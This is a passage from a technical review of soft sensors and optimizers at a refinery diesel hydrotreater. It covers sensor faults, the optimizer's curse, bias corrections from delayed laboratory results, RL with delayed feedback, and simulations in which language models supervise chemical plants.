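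Engineers can break the link fairly cheaply. A limit check with its own thermocouple reads the true 355 °C. If the soft sensor averages two thermocouples and only one is faulty, the average is 2.5 °C low, the bed settles at 352.5 °C with 8 ppm of sulfur, and a validation check can detect the disagreement between the two. The SIS would still trip at the right temperature, unless years of the same heat have aged its own thermocouples in the same way.

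### A changed plant and unfamiliar settings

Even with perfect inputs, a soft sensor gives wrong estimates when the relation between temperature and sulfur changes. Suppose the catalyst loses activity, and the true sulfur content becomes 12 − 0.8(T − 350) ppm. At 350 °C the estimate is still 10 ppm, but the diesel contains 12 ppm. The optimizer should raise the bed to 352.5 °C, but it leaves the setpoint unchanged because the estimate is on target. A new crude oil with sulfur compounds that are harder to remove would have the same effect suddenly.

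A refinery in Bratislava used a soft sensor with a single input, a pressure-corrected temperature, and its operators had had good experience with it. Then feedstock and operating conditions changed, large gaps opened between the sensor's estimates and the laboratory results, and management was unsure why. Mojto and colleagues tested whether more elaborate models would cope better. When they assigned laboratory results to training and testing at random, all six new models beat the old sensor. Partial least squares (PLS) had a typical error of 0.085, on a scale normalized to run from 0 to 1, against 0.105 for the old sensor. When they trained on the first half of the period and tested on the second, the error of PLS rose to 0.158 and that of the old sensor only to 0.114. Only one new model, based on principal components, still beat the old sensor.

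Splitting the data by date is the realistic test for a sensor that will run on future data. A random split puts samples from the same week on both sides, so the model is tested on the same catalyst and feed it was trained on. At a distillation column in the same refinery, most of the new models beat the existing sensor on later data too, the best by 18%, so simple sensors do not always hold up better over time. The column's operating conditions had varied a good deal during the training period, so the training data covered more of the conditions that came later.

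The optimizer's own setpoint moves can also take the process outside the range of the training data. Operators mostly avoid extremes, so the records contain few of them, but the economic gain often lies toward the edge of normal operation. For example, the sulfur formula predicts zero sulfur at 362.5 °C and a negative amount above that, but in a real reactor the curve flattens because the last few ppm are the hardest to remove.

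Mojto and colleagues tested extrapolation in their 2023 paper with simulated data, where they knew the true relation. They created 100 data sets with two operating regimes. When they trained on both regimes, a neural network was more accurate than a single linear model. When they trained on one regime and tested on the other, every type of sensor became less accurate, and the network was the least accurate. Their network had one neuron and no hidden layer, so the experiment shows little about how a large modern network would extrapolate. But the neuron's output levels off at the ends of its range, and the linear model's does not. Two models can therefore agree closely within the range of the training data and disagree outside it, where the training data can't be used to determine which is right.

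### Records made under control

The strangest failure comes from the operators' past good work. In the archive, the bed temperature did not vary at random. Operators raised it *because* the feed contained more sulfur. Write the effect of the feed on the product as a disturbance $d$, in ppm:

$$s = 10 - 0.8\,(T - 350) + d.$$

Suppose the operators always corrected for half of it. When a bad feed would have added 4 ppm, they raised the bed by 2.5 °C, which removed 2 ppm, and the product came out at 12 ppm. When a clean feed would have taken off 4 ppm, they cooled the bed by 2.5 °C and the product came out at 8. Every point in the archive then lies on the line

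$$s = 10 + 0.8\,(T - 350).$$

The slope has the right size but the wrong sign. A soft sensor that learns this line from temperature alone predicts sulfur perfectly on both training and held-out data, as long as the operators keep their habit. An optimizer that uses it to bring sulfur from 10 to 8 ppm will cool the bed by 2.5 °C, which lowers the estimate to 8 ppm but raises the true sulfur to 12 ppm.

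Real archives are seldom this clean, and a process engineer would reject a model in which a hotter bed removes less sulfur. A milder form of the error is harder to spot. If operators corrected for nearly all of each disturbance, the product sulfur hardly varied, and temperature has almost no effect in the fitted model. With 30 inputs, several of which move together, nobody can check the sign of every effect by eye.

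Adding the feed's sulfur content as an input helps only if the temperature sometimes moved for reasons other than the feed. If the temperature always followed the feed by the same rule, the two inputs carry the same information and no method can separate their effects. Engineers can supply the missing variation with test moves, stepping the temperature up and down regardless of the feed. These tests produce some off-target product, and plants tend to keep them short.

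### Why the search finds the errors

All the failures so far would also mislead a careful person. An optimizer adds another error simply by choosing, even when the estimates are right on average.

Suppose it compares $n$ settings. Setting $i$ has a true value $v_i$ and an estimated value $V_i = v_i + \varepsilon_i$, where each error $\varepsilon_i$ averages zero. The optimizer picks the setting $k$ with the highest estimate. Since $V_k$ is at least as large as every other $V_j$,

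$$E[V_k] \;\ge\; \max_j E[V_j] \;=\; \max_j v_j \;\ge\; E[v_k].$$

On average, the chosen setting is therefore worth no more than its estimate, and usually less. The first step is a case of Jensen's inequality, which *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) uses to derive the same bias for data-driven optimization in general. Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and stressed that it occurs even when the estimates themselves are unbiased. The optimizer chooses a setting partly because it is good and partly because its estimate happens to be too high.

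If all $n$ settings are equally good and the errors in their estimates are independent and normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, the setting with the highest estimate is the one with the largest error. Its estimate is too high by $\sigma m_n$ on average, where $m_n$ is the average of the largest of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. The table in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives $m_n$ as 1.54 for 10 draws and 2.51 for 100.

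Suppose that many combinations of hydrotreater inlet temperature, hydrogen flow and feed rate all give a true sulfur content of 9 ppm, and that the soft sensor's error is 0.5 ppm. The lowest estimate among 10 of these settings is about 8.2 ppm, and among 100 it is about 7.7 ppm. If the optimizer picks the lowest of the 100 and its target is 9 ppm, it cools the bed to save fuel until the estimate reaches 9 ppm. The true sulfur is then about 10.3 ppm, which is above the limit, even though no instrument is faulty and the soft sensor is right on average.

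The calculation assumes that all the options are equally good, which is the worst case. In a 2007 correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler give figures for three options whose true values are evenly spaced. When the true values are equal, the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 standard deviations on average. The shortfall drops to 0.54 when neighbouring options are one standard deviation apart, and to 0.07 when they are three apart, because the best option is then almost always chosen. Near an economic optimum, though, many settings are nearly equal, so an optimizer that has already found most of the savings operates close to the worst case.

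Errors are also rarely independent. Two settings half a degree apart pass through the same smooth model and get almost the same error. *Improving the Power of Bonferroni Adjustments* (2026) writes equally correlated normal variables as a shared part plus an individual part, which for errors with correlation $\rho$ gives

$$\varepsilon_i = \sigma\left(\sqrt{\rho}\,Z_0 + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,Z_i\right),$$

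where $Z_0$ and all the $Z_i$ are independent standard normal variables. The shared part $Z_0$ raises or lowers every estimate alike, so it has no influence on which setting wins. Only the individual part does, and the overrating shrinks to $\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}\,m_n$. (Owen and Steck (1962), in *Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution*, showed how to get such averages from the independent case.) With a correlation of 0.75 and 100 settings, the winner is overrated by about 1.25 standard deviations instead of 2.5.

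Shared error doesn't change how the settings rank, but it remains in full when the estimate is compared with a limit. The thermocouple that reads 5 °C low causes an almost purely shared error. It adds 4 ppm to the estimate for every setting, which keeps their order the same but shifts the whole plant relative to a fixed limit.

The effect of an error also depends on whether it lasts. If the estimate contains fresh noise at each decision, the optimizer moves every five minutes to whichever setting the noise happens to favor, and an engineer can see the frequent moves in the trends. A lasting error in the model instead leads the optimizer to settle at a setting where the estimate is too favorable, and the steady setpoint looks like convergence.

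*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows how large a persistent error can be in a model that passes every ordinary test. In its example, the true result rises in a straight line as a control variable goes from 0 to $t_0$, then drops steeply to zero at 1. The model is a straight line through the origin, fitted to unlimited, noiseless data spread evenly over the whole range. With $t_0 = 0.99$, its typical error is under 6% of the peak value. But the model picks 1 as the best setting and predicts 99.5% of the peak there, where the true result is zero. Refitting the model to fresh validation data would not help, because it would give the same line.

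They concede that such a cliff is unlikely in one dimension, but argue that a model with many inputs has far more room for small regions of large error. They study decisions that analysts evaluate on paper, whereas a plant operator whose diesel goes off specification will find out within hours. Their result therefore applies more directly to training the controller and forecasting its savings. A controller that learns by RL against a model of the plant, as Imubit's does, can make thousands of attempts to find the model's errors before it moves a real valve. A forecast of savings computed with the same model will be too high because of the same errors. In a simulation of refugee placement that Bastani and colleagues built so that no policy could beat random assignment, the standard method still estimated employment gains of about 60%.

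### Back-off and uncertainty estimates

The oldest remedy is to aim short of the limit. If the soft sensor's error is normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the plant accepts a probability $\delta$ of exceeding the limit, the back-off for a single setting is

$$b = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\delta),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For an error of 0.5 ppm and a probability of 5%, that is 1.64 × 0.5, or about 0.8 ppm, so the target is 9.2 ppm. This formula ignores the selection effect. When the optimizer picks the best-looking of $n$ equally good settings with independent errors, the chance that the largest error stays below $b$ is the product of $n$ separate chances, and the required back-off becomes

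$$b_n = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left((1-\delta)^{1/n}\right).$$

It is 1.3 ppm for 10 settings and 1.6 ppm for 100. With correlated errors, it falls between these figures and the original 0.8 ppm.

A bias needs its own allowance. To cover a thermocouple that might read 5 °C high, the plant needs 4 ppm more back-off from the sulfur limit, which means running the bed 5 °C hotter all the time. If the thermocouple instead reads 5 °C low, with this allowance the bed is at a true 360 °C, only 5 °C from its limit. Back-off from the sulfur limit reduces the margin on the temperature limit, so an engineer has to set the two together. There will be constant pressure to cut the back-off, because an economic optimizer is designed to reduce it.

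A fixed margin treats every setting alike. Some models supply an uncertainty $\hat\sigma(x)$ for each setting $x$, and the optimizer can then require

$$\hat{s}(x) + \kappa\,\hat\sigma(x) \le 10,$$

where $\hat{s}(x)$ is the estimated sulfur and $\kappa$ sets the degree of caution. Gaussian process regression, which Lawrence and colleagues found in two of the 13 industrial reports, computes such a variance directly, and it grows as the inputs move away from the training data. This is a good defence against extrapolation. Against a faulty input it does nothing, because the model computes its uncertainty from the readings it receives. A displayed 350 °C lies in the middle of the training data, so the stated uncertainty is at its smallest while the estimate is 4 ppm off. The search can also exploit errors in $\hat\sigma$ itself and favour the settings where the model is most overconfident.

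Smith and Winkler's own remedy is to pull each estimate toward a prior expectation. If the true values of the settings scatter around a mean $\mu_0$ with standard deviation $\tau$, the corrected estimate is

$$\mu_0 + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(V_i - \mu_0).$$

With $\mu_0$ at 9 ppm and $\tau$ and $\sigma$ both 0.5 ppm, an estimate of 7.7 ppm becomes 8.35 ppm. If every setting has the same $\sigma$, the correction makes the expected result less optimistic without changing the ranking, which still helps an optimizer that compares the result with a limit. If $\sigma$ differs between settings, the correction can change which one the optimizer chooses. However, $\tau$ and $\mu_0$ are hard to know. Readers raised the same objection in the comments on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a popular account of the method. For a plant, both values would have to come from the same archive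 that trained the soft sensor.

### Staying near the data

A designer can forbid the optimizer to move far from the model's data, which avoids having to estimate how wrong the model might be there. Bastani and colleagues list methods that penalize a learned policy for departing from the historical one. In a plant, engineers can monitor the distance $d$ that they use to clean the training data during operation, and hold back or switch off the optimizer when $d$ grows too large. An anonymous engineer recommends this in the Control.com discussion *How do you know when a soft sensor / inferential model has silently gone wrong?*, together with checks on the inputs and on the gap between the estimate and the laboratory result, and says that a doubtful estimate should be taken out of closed-loop control. This is one person's advice, but it fits the theory well.

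The Bratislava figures suggest how hard the threshold is to set. A test that flags almost half of a unit's normal history would keep an optimizer off about half the time. Raising the share of points that the test should accept from 99.7% to 99.9% would have brought it close to the more robust method, so a small change in the setting determines whether the test stops the optimizer too often. The test can sometimes detect the thermocouple that reads low. Because the distance accounts for how the inputs vary together, it can reveal the smaller difference between the inlet and bed readings, unless the archive includes periods when an aged catalyst had the same effect.

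Tight bounds also cost money. An optimizer limited to what operators have already done can do it more consistently, but it can't capture gains that require going beyond past practice.

### Switching and adapting models

A soft sensor can cover several operating states by switching between linear models, each fitted to one state. In a simulated example with two states, Mojto and colleagues cut the error from 0.064 with a single model to 0.032 with two. However, the two models may give different estimates at the boundary between states, and Mojto and colleagues warn that the resulting jump can destabilize a controller.

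Suppose the hydrotreater's soft sensor switches between two models at 352 °C, and the target is 8 ppm. Just below 352 °C, one model estimates 8.5 ppm, so the optimizer raises the bed temperature. Just above it, the other model estimates 7.5 ppm, so the optimizer lowers the temperature again. Because no temperature near the boundary gives an estimate of 8 ppm, the setpoint moves back and forth across 352 °C even though the feed and catalyst haven't changed.

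Forcing the two models to meet at the boundary removes the jump but reduces accuracy. In the simulated example, the error rose to 0.079, worse than with a single model, and fell to 0.026 only when the method also optimized how the data were divided between the models. On the refinery's data, with two inputs, the error was 0.092 for the pair with a jump, 0.133 for the continuous pair, and 0.098 for the continuous pair with optimized grouping. A single linear model with the same inputs had an error of 0.095, so for that unit a second model did not improve accuracy when the signal had to be smooth.

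Adaptive soft sensors update their parameters as new laboratory results arrive. They are the natural way to handle an ageing catalyst, yet fewer than a third of the soft sensors in Lawrence and colleagues' survey were adaptive. The simplest version is a bias update, which shifts the estimate to match the laboratory result.

Adaptation also hides instrument faults. If the soft sensor relearns its formula while the thermocouple reads 5 °C low, it associates a reading of 345 °C with 10 ppm. The sulfur estimate is then correct again, and the optimizer brings the bed back to a true 350 °C. But the disagreement with the laboratory, the best clue to the fault, disappears. The temperature display still reads 5 °C low, and the limit check still uses that reading.

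Then a technician replaces the thermocouple. The reading rises from 345 to 350 °C, though the bed's temperature hasn't changed, and the soft sensor's estimate, still based on the relearned formula, drops from 10 ppm to 6 ppm. The optimizer cools the bed by 5 °C to bring the estimate back to target, and the diesel leaves the unit with 14 ppm of sulfur until enough new laboratory results arrive to correct the formula again.

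## Laboratory analyses: delay, time alignment and correction of estimates

The laboratory measures the sulfur in the diesel directly, so a bed thermocouple that reads low cannot affect the result. This makes laboratory analysis the best check on the soft sensor. But the results arrive hours late and depend on several people's work, so even an accurate analysis can mislead the optimizer.

### From the sample point to the database

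At 08:00 an operator walks to the hydrotreater's sample point, flushes the line, fills a bottle and registers the sample. Someone takes the bottle to the laboratory, where a technician analyzes it. At 10:00 the result appears in the laboratory's database, and the DCS collects it from there.

The recorded sampling time is often wrong. King writes in *Practical Process Control Part 22* that laboratory databases often hold the scheduled time rather than the actual one. Many plants give operators a switch in the DCS to mark the moment of sampling, but Siang and colleagues warn that operators may flip it too early or too late. King recommends a switch at the sample point that logs the time automatically and prints a label for the bottle, as is common in pharmaceutical plants. Diesel also takes time to reach a distant sample point, especially when it flows slowly through a long line.

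The sample may also not be representative of the diesel being produced. If the operator doesn't flush a long line thoroughly, some of the sample is old diesel left in the line. A sample drawn while the unit is moving between two states may represent only a few minutes of production.

The analysis adds its own error. Siang and colleagues describe laboratory instruments that drift slowly until a calibration suddenly brings them back. Laboratories can watch for this with control charts, using the procedures in ASTM's *Standard Practice for Applying Statistical Quality Assurance and Control Charting Techniques*. However, a laboratory's own checks probably understate the total error. Rockwell Automation's *Lab Bias Tab*, documentation for a soft sensor product, notes that laboratories have their lead technicians run these checks on standard samples. Ordinary results also vary with the operator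 who drew the sample, the technician who analyzed it and any change in the sample on the way to the laboratory.

Even a perfect result is 10 hours old just before the next one arrives, and the optimizer has made 120 moves since the sample. If a technician enters the next result an hour late, the optimizer will have made 132. If a feed that is harder to treat arrives just after the 08:00 sample, it first shows up in the result at 18:00. *Controlling Diesel Hydrotreaters*, in Control Engineering, describes a real US hydrotreater with a capacity of 20,000 barrels a day, which would make more than 8,000 barrels in that time.

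### Online analyzers

That refinery had a reliable analyzer that continuously measured sulfur in the product, but its reading trailed the reactor by two to three hours because the diesel had to pass through the rest of the unit first. An optimizer that acts every 5 minutes would make 24 to 36 moves before the reading showed any effect of the first one. The tubing that carries the sample to an analyzer adds further lag, and ASTM's *Standard Guide for Prediction of Analyzer Sample System Lag Times* recommends using the predicted lag to decide how often an optimizer should act.

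Some analyzers also report only at intervals. In a discussion published by ISA, a society of automation engineers, Michel Ruel estimates that a control loop fed by an analyzer that updates every 20 minutes would take more than an hour to respond. Ruel prefers to use the analyzer to correct a soft sensor.

Engineers at the US refinery report that improved control cut the variation in product sulfur by 70%, despite a delay of two to three hours. This let the operators raise the average sulfur from 4.7 to 6.1 ppm, against a limit of 10 ppm, and run the reactor cooler. When the analyzer is out of service, the controls hold the average bed temperature constant instead. This is a sensible fallback, but it relies entirely on the bed thermocouples while the plant is without its fastest check on them.

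Other analyzers are less reliable. *Intelligent Soft Sensors for Inferential Monitoring of Hydrodesulfurization Process Analyzers* (2025), a University of Zagreb study of an industrial diesel hydrotreater, reports that a usable period was hard to select from two years of records, partly because the analyzer sometimes malfunctioned. Even in the 11 days chosen, the analyzer's readings sometimes differed greatly from the results of laboratory tests, which were done on the diesel about four times a day. The soft sensors were trained to reproduce the analyzer's readings, so they may have learned some of its errors.

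In *Soft sensor design for the optimisation of parallel debutaniser columns*, Küsel, Wiid and Craig (2020) describe an analyzer at Sasol, a South African fuel and chemical company, that measured an impurity in butane every 20 minutes. Its readings were well below the laboratory results, and the operators did not trust it. Küsel and colleagues rescaled the readings to match the laboratory results and proposed using the rescaled readings to correct their soft sensors. They preferred these to the laboratory results because the analyzer's timestamps were reliable, while the laboratory's often weren't.

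### Comparing values from the same moment

In a bias update, each new result changes the correction $b$ that the soft sensor adds to its estimate:

$$b_{\text{new}} = b_{\text{old}} + \lambda\,(\text{laboratory value} - \text{estimate at sampling time}).$$

The estimate in the formula already includes $b_{\text{old}}$, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the difference that the update corrects.

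The correction has to compare the laboratory result with the estimate from the time of sampling. Suppose the thermocouple is working properly and the soft sensor is exactly right. At 08:00 both the diesel and the estimate are at 12 ppm. The optimizer raises the bed temperature by 2.5 °C, and by 10:00 both are at 10 ppm. Then the laboratory reports 12 ppm for the 08:00 sample. This matches the 08:00 estimate, so the error is zero and $b$ stays at zero. If the result is compared with the present estimate instead, the soft sensor appears to be 2 ppm too low. A full correction ($\lambda = 1$) raises the estimate to 12 ppm, and the optimizer heats the bed by another 2.5 °C. The diesel then contains 8 ppm while the screen shows 10 ppm, and the false correction stays in place until the next result arrives at 18:00.

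An error in the recorded sampling time has the same effect on a smaller scale. If sulfur is falling by 1 ppm an hour and the recorded time is half an hour late, the bias update is based on a false error of 0.5 ppm. If the unit is steady, a wrong time does no harm. King notes that such errors average out when an engineer builds a soft sensor from many records, but a bias update uses one result at a time.

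Averaging the estimate over a period around the sampling time makes its comparison with the laboratory result less sensitive to a wrong timestamp. Weaver, a control engineer at ExxonMobil, averages sensor readings over an hour when pairing them with laboratory results to build a model. Weaver thinks the right period depends on how far the engineer trusts the recorded times and how much the process varies. A long average also blurs real changes within that period. For analyzers, King recommends delaying and smoothing a copy of the estimate so that it responds as slowly as the analyzer does, then comparing that copy with the analyzer's reading.

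Poor time alignment can make the estimate unstable. In *Soft Sensor Design for Restricted Variable Sampling Time*, Griesing-Scheiwe, Shardt and colleagues (2020) simulated a stirred reactor whose measurements arrived every 3 to 5 minutes, with a delay of 1 to 2 minutes. A standard bias update designed for a fixed 4-minute interval often compared a measurement with the estimate for a different time, so its corrections overshot and the estimate oscillated with growing amplitude. Updates designed for fixed intervals of 3 or 5 minutes behaved similarly.

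A redesigned update that allowed for the whole range of intervals remained stable. Griesing-Scheiwe and colleagues proved that it is always stable if the delay is shorter than the interval and the longest interval is less than twice the shortest. The hydrotreater's normal schedule meets both conditions, but if the operators miss two samples in a row, the interval grows from 8 hours to 24 and the proof no longer applies. No controller acted on the estimate in the simulation, and an optimizer that moves the plant in response to each false correction could make the oscillation worse.

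### How much of each result to use

With $\lambda = 0.5$, a lasting error of 4 ppm falls to 2 ppm after the first result, 1 ppm after the second and 0.5 ppm after the third. The third correction comes 16 hours after the first if results arrive every 8 hours. A full correction would remove the error at once, but it would also copy every random laboratory error into the estimate.

Quelhas and Pinto, in *Soft sensor models*, worked out the cost of this copying. Let $e_0$ be the soft sensor's uncorrected error at sampling time and $e_t$ its error $t$ hours later, both with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. Correcting by a fraction $\lambda$ leaves an error of $e_t - \lambda e_0$. If the errors at the two times are unrelated, its variance is

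$$\sigma^2(1 + \lambda^2).$$

A full correction therefore doubles the variance, and a half correction raises it by 25%. The running update above also carries over parts of earlier results, so its increase is 33% for $\lambda = 0.5$. But the correction removes a constant error that the soft sensor would otherwise keep indefinitely. Quelhas and Pinto suggest a factor of one half as a compromise, and Rockwell Automation uses 0.5 as its default.

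King calls routine updating flawed, even with a typical factor of 0.35, because it treats random and lasting errors alike. King's alternative is to add up the differences between the laboratory results and the estimates. Random differences mostly cancel, so the running total stays roughly level, but a lasting error of 0.5 ppm makes it climb by about 0.5 ppm per result. The engineer takes the correction from the slope and applies it in one step. King's example uses six results, which would take about two days to collect in the hydrotreater. Routine updating with a factor of 0.35 would have made only 92% of the correction in that time.

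Friedman (2008), in *To b(ias) or not to b(ias)?*, rejects both never updating the bias and updating it daily with each laboratory result. For the catalytic cracking unit at the Bratislava refinery, Mojto and colleagues report that bias corrections had a relative frequency of 23 to 28%, depending on the soft sensor.

Quelhas and Pinto show that adding a constant corrects the estimate at every setting only if the disturbance adds the same amount everywhere. Suppose a new feed raises the true sulfur by 20% at every temperature. Where the soft sensor estimates 10 ppm, the diesel contains 12 ppm, so the update adds 2 ppm. The optimizer then heats the bed until the uncorrected estimate is 8 ppm and the corrected one is 10 ppm, but the diesel there contains only 9.6 ppm. Rockwell Automation's software can instead multiply the estimate by a factor, which would be exact in this case. The engineer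 has to judge which form fits the likely disturbances.

### A correction that hides a faulty thermocouple

With the thermocouple reading 5 °C low, the optimizer had settled at an estimate of 10 ppm, but the laboratory reports 6 ppm. A full correction sets $b$ to −4 ppm, and the optimizer cools the bed until the corrected estimate returns to 10 ppm. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the plant reaches the same operating point in steps, provided it settles before each new sample.

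| | Correction $b$ | True sulfur | True bed temperature | Displayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first result | 0 ppm | 6 ppm | 355 °C | 350 °C |
| After the first result | −2 ppm | 8 ppm | 352.5 °C | 347.5 °C |
| After the second | −3 ppm | 9 ppm | 351.3 °C | 346.3 °C |
| After the third | −3.5 ppm | 9.5 ppm | 350.6 °C | 345.6 °C |
| Full correction | −4 ppm | 10 ppm | 350 °C | 345 °C |

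The disagreement with the laboratory disappears, as it did when the soft sensor relearned its formula, but the thermocouple still reads low. The bed appears to be 20 °C below its 365 °C limit when it is only 15 °C below. This does no harm until the plant needs a hotter bed, for example to treat a harder feed. The optimizer can then raise the bed temperature until the display shows 365 °C, when the true temperature is 370 °C.

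An engineer who plots $b$ can still see the fault, because $b$ grows as a thermocouple drifts, even though the corrected estimate looks normal. In the table, an alarm at ±2.5 ppm would go off after the second result. Rockwell Automation's software can also cap the correction. With a cap at 2.5 ppm, the remaining 1.5 ppm stays visible as a difference between the corrected estimate and the laboratory result.

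The sign of $b$ helps to distinguish this fault from an ageing catalyst. An aged catalyst leaves more sulfur than the soft sensor estimates, so $b$ becomes positive, while the faulty thermocouple makes it negative. The two effects can cancel. If the catalyst has aged enough to add 4 ppm at every temperature while the thermocouple has drifted 5 °C low, the laboratory results match the uncorrected estimates and $b$ stays at zero, so they do not reveal that the displayed temperature is still wrong.

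A negative $b$ could also come from an easier feed or a laboratory instrument that reads low, so someone still has to find the cause. *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* (2026) proposes software for this that uses a large language model. The software processes shift logs, maintenance records and a few process signals to assess whether the error more likely comes from a measurement bias or a change in the process. An operator's note about a repaired transmitter can identify the cause when the process signals cannot. However, the software is meant to improve the estimate quickly, and a faulty thermocouple would still need repair.

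### Rejecting bad results and true bad news

A mix-up of sample bottles can lead to a false result of 40 ppm, and a bias update that used it would make the optimizer heat the bed sharply. Software therefore screens laboratory results before using them to update the bias. Rockwell Automation's software ignores a result that is above a maximum, below a minimum or too far from the previous sample. Küsel and colleagues also check the range and rate of change of the bias correction.

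Checks that reject large changes between laboratory results can discard a correct result when the process has really changed. Suppose the last result was 9 ppm, the largest accepted change is 4 ppm, and a feed arrives that is much harder to desulfurize. The next result is correctly 15 ppm, but the software rejects it. The soft sensor, which has no input for the feed, continues to estimate 10 ppm, and the plant makes diesel with 15 ppm of sulfur for at least another 8 hours. The software will accept a second result of 15 ppm if it compares each new result with the last one received, but it can keep rejecting correct results indefinitely if it compares them with the last one accepted.

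At many plants, an operator decides whether to accept a laboratory result, as Siang and colleagues describe. An experienced operator may have good reason to reject one, such as knowing that the sample line was blocked that morning. But the operator also sees the soft sensor's estimate, and a result of 6 ppm looks suspicious beside a steady estimate of 10 ppm. In the thermocouple case, rejecting the result would leave the fault in place.

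Weaver's rule for training data is to remove an outlier only for a physical reason, such as a shutdown or a faulty sensor, and never on a statistical test alone. The same rule would suit live results. When a result fails a check and nobody can explain why, the plant can draw another sample at once and block optimizer moves that raise sulfur until the second result arrives. This wastes some fuel if the first result was wrong, but otherwise prevents hours of off-specification diesel.

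### Learning from late results

An RL optimizer can also use laboratory results to reward or penalize its moves. *Structural Equivalence and Learning Dynamics in Delayed Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sintes, Bušić and Zhu, 2026) distinguishes delayed rewards, which mainly disrupt learning, from delayed observations, which also affect how well the trained controller can act. A laboratory result can be both, because the optimizer can use it to evaluate past moves and to choose the next one.

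When a reward is delayed, the learner must determine which move caused it. In the alignment example above, the diesel contained 12 ppm sulfur at 08:00, when the bed was cool, but the penalty arrived at 10:00, when the bed was 2.5 °C hotter. A learner that attributes the penalty to its latest move wrongly learns that heating the bed raises sulfur. Storing every move with its time and waiting for the matching result corrects this error, but each result still reflects many earlier moves because the bed warms slowly.

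When an observation is delayed, the learner needs to know which actions it has taken since the observation was made. *Delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning for environments with delayed feedback* (2026) gives the standard solution of treating the last observed state and all actions taken since then as a new, larger state. Ordinary RL methods then work, but the number of states grows quickly. With only three choices per move (raise, hold or lower), there are $3^{120}$, or about $10^{57}$, possible sequences of 120 moves. The hydrotreater's case is milder because its temperature and flow measurements arrive within seconds and only the sulfur measurement is delayed.

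*Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* (2025) notes that delay would not, in principle, reduce performance in a fully predictable plant, because the learner could calculate the present state from an old one and its own actions since then. It also gives an example with random changes in which a single step of delay halves the best achievable result. Unmeasured feed changes make delay harmful in a refinery in the same way, because no algorithm can determine today's feed from yesterday's sample. *Can Hindsight Critics Guide Delayed Actors?* (2026) reports that a method using hindsight during training recovered part of the performance that a common RL algorithm loses to delay.

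Results can also arrive out of order, for example if a technician repeats the 08:00 analysis and finishes it after the 16:00 one. *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025) assumes that the controller uses an observation only after it has received and used all earlier ones. This keeps the history in order, but in a plant it would leave the 16:00 result unused until the 08:00 one arrived. Sorting results by sampling time lets the optimizer use the 16:00 result at once, and the late one can still go into the training record.

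### Limits on the age of a result

A laboratory result can be too old to use, so Rockwell Automation's software ignores any result that takes longer than a set maximum to arrive. *Introducing Feedback Delays to Non-Delayed Adversarial MDPs* (2026) uses a similar rule in learning theory. The learner skips every round whose feedback takes longer than a threshold, and the paper still proves a bound on how far the learner falls short of the best fixed policy.

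The right limit depends on how long the soft sensor's errors last. If the errors at sampling time and $t$ hours later have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance after a single correction becomes

$$\sigma^2(1 - 2\lambda\rho + \lambda^2),$$

so the correction helps only while $\rho$ is greater than $\lambda/2$. Suppose the correlation halves every 12 hours, mainly because the feed changes. A full correction then helps for 12 hours and a half correction for 24. On the normal schedule, the newest result is never more than 10 hours old, so both are useful. If the operators miss one sample, the result ages to 18 hours, and by then a full correction makes the variance 29% larger than no correction at all, while a half correction still makes it 10% smaller. An error from a drifted thermocouple lasts for weeks, so a correction for it stays useful much longer.

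The plant needs a limit on the time since the last accepted sample, in addition to a limit on how late a result may arrive. If the laboratory closes for a holiday weekend, no results arrive, so the lateness limit is never triggered and the last correction stays in force.

Resetting $b$ to zero when that limit passes would be a mistake. In the thermocouple case, the reset would raise the estimate from 10 to 14 ppm, and the optimizer would heat the bed by 5 °C. It is safer to keep the last correction and increase the back-off as the result ages, or to return the setpoint to the operators until the laboratory reports again.

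## Simulation experiments with imperfect feedback

A simulator can run the same week at the hydrotreater twice, once with an accurate bed thermocouple and once with one that reads 5 °C low. If everything else is identical, any difference in the diesel comes from the thermocouple. Recent experiments with learned controllers often don't make this kind of comparison. *GP–RL–MPC* (2026), for example, combines MPC with reinforcement learning on a simulated stirred-tank reactor, and its controller receives the full state with no added measurement noise.

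In *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, Alhazmi (2026) put a general-purpose reasoning model in charge of the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant. The model could adjust setpoints and activate ready-made protective controls. Alhazmi ran 13 scenarios with three noise seeds each. With only the basic control loops, 15 of the 39 runs ended in a protective shutdown. The reasoning model and a conventional controller that experts had engineered for this plant each kept it within its limits in all 39 runs. The readings were noisy, but the scenarios consisted of process disturbances and new product targets, with no sensor faults. The experiments therefore provide strong evidence about handling plant upsets but very little about handling faulty measurements.

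### A pressure sensor that reads 1.2 bar low

In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) injected a sensor fault into a simulated plant. The plant makes acetone and hydrogen from isopropanol in a reactor and purifies the acetone in a distillation column. Language models supervise it by changing setpoints or starting standby pumps.

A control loop normally holds the reactor at 3.0 bar by venting hydrogen. In the fault, the pressure sensor suddenly reads 1.2 bar low, so the loop receives a reading of 1.8 bar and closes the vent. The reading would return to 3.0 bar only at a true pressure of 4.2 bar, but a protective interlock that uses the true pressure cuts the reactor's heating and opens the vents at 4.0 bar.

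Without a supervisor, a false pressure reading in one unit stops the plant after about three hours, because the liquid level at the bottom of the distillation column, a different unit, gets too high. The level probably rises because the reactor, without heating, converts less isopropanol, which then collects there.

A statistical monitor tracking 42 signals flagged the fault within a minute. This was an easy case, since the error appeared suddenly and equalled 40% of the normal pressure. Identifying the fault was harder because a partly blocked hydrogen vent has similar early symptoms. A rule-based diagnosis ranked a true fault first in 14 of 20 fault scenarios.

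Vyas and Mercangöz ran the 20 scenarios with 25 combinations of language model, decision schedule and safety check, once each, which makes 500 runs. The plant stopped in 18 scenarios without a supervisor and in only 5 with the best combinations. Five of the scenarios include the pressure fault, but four of those add other faults, which largely determine when the unsupervised plant stops:

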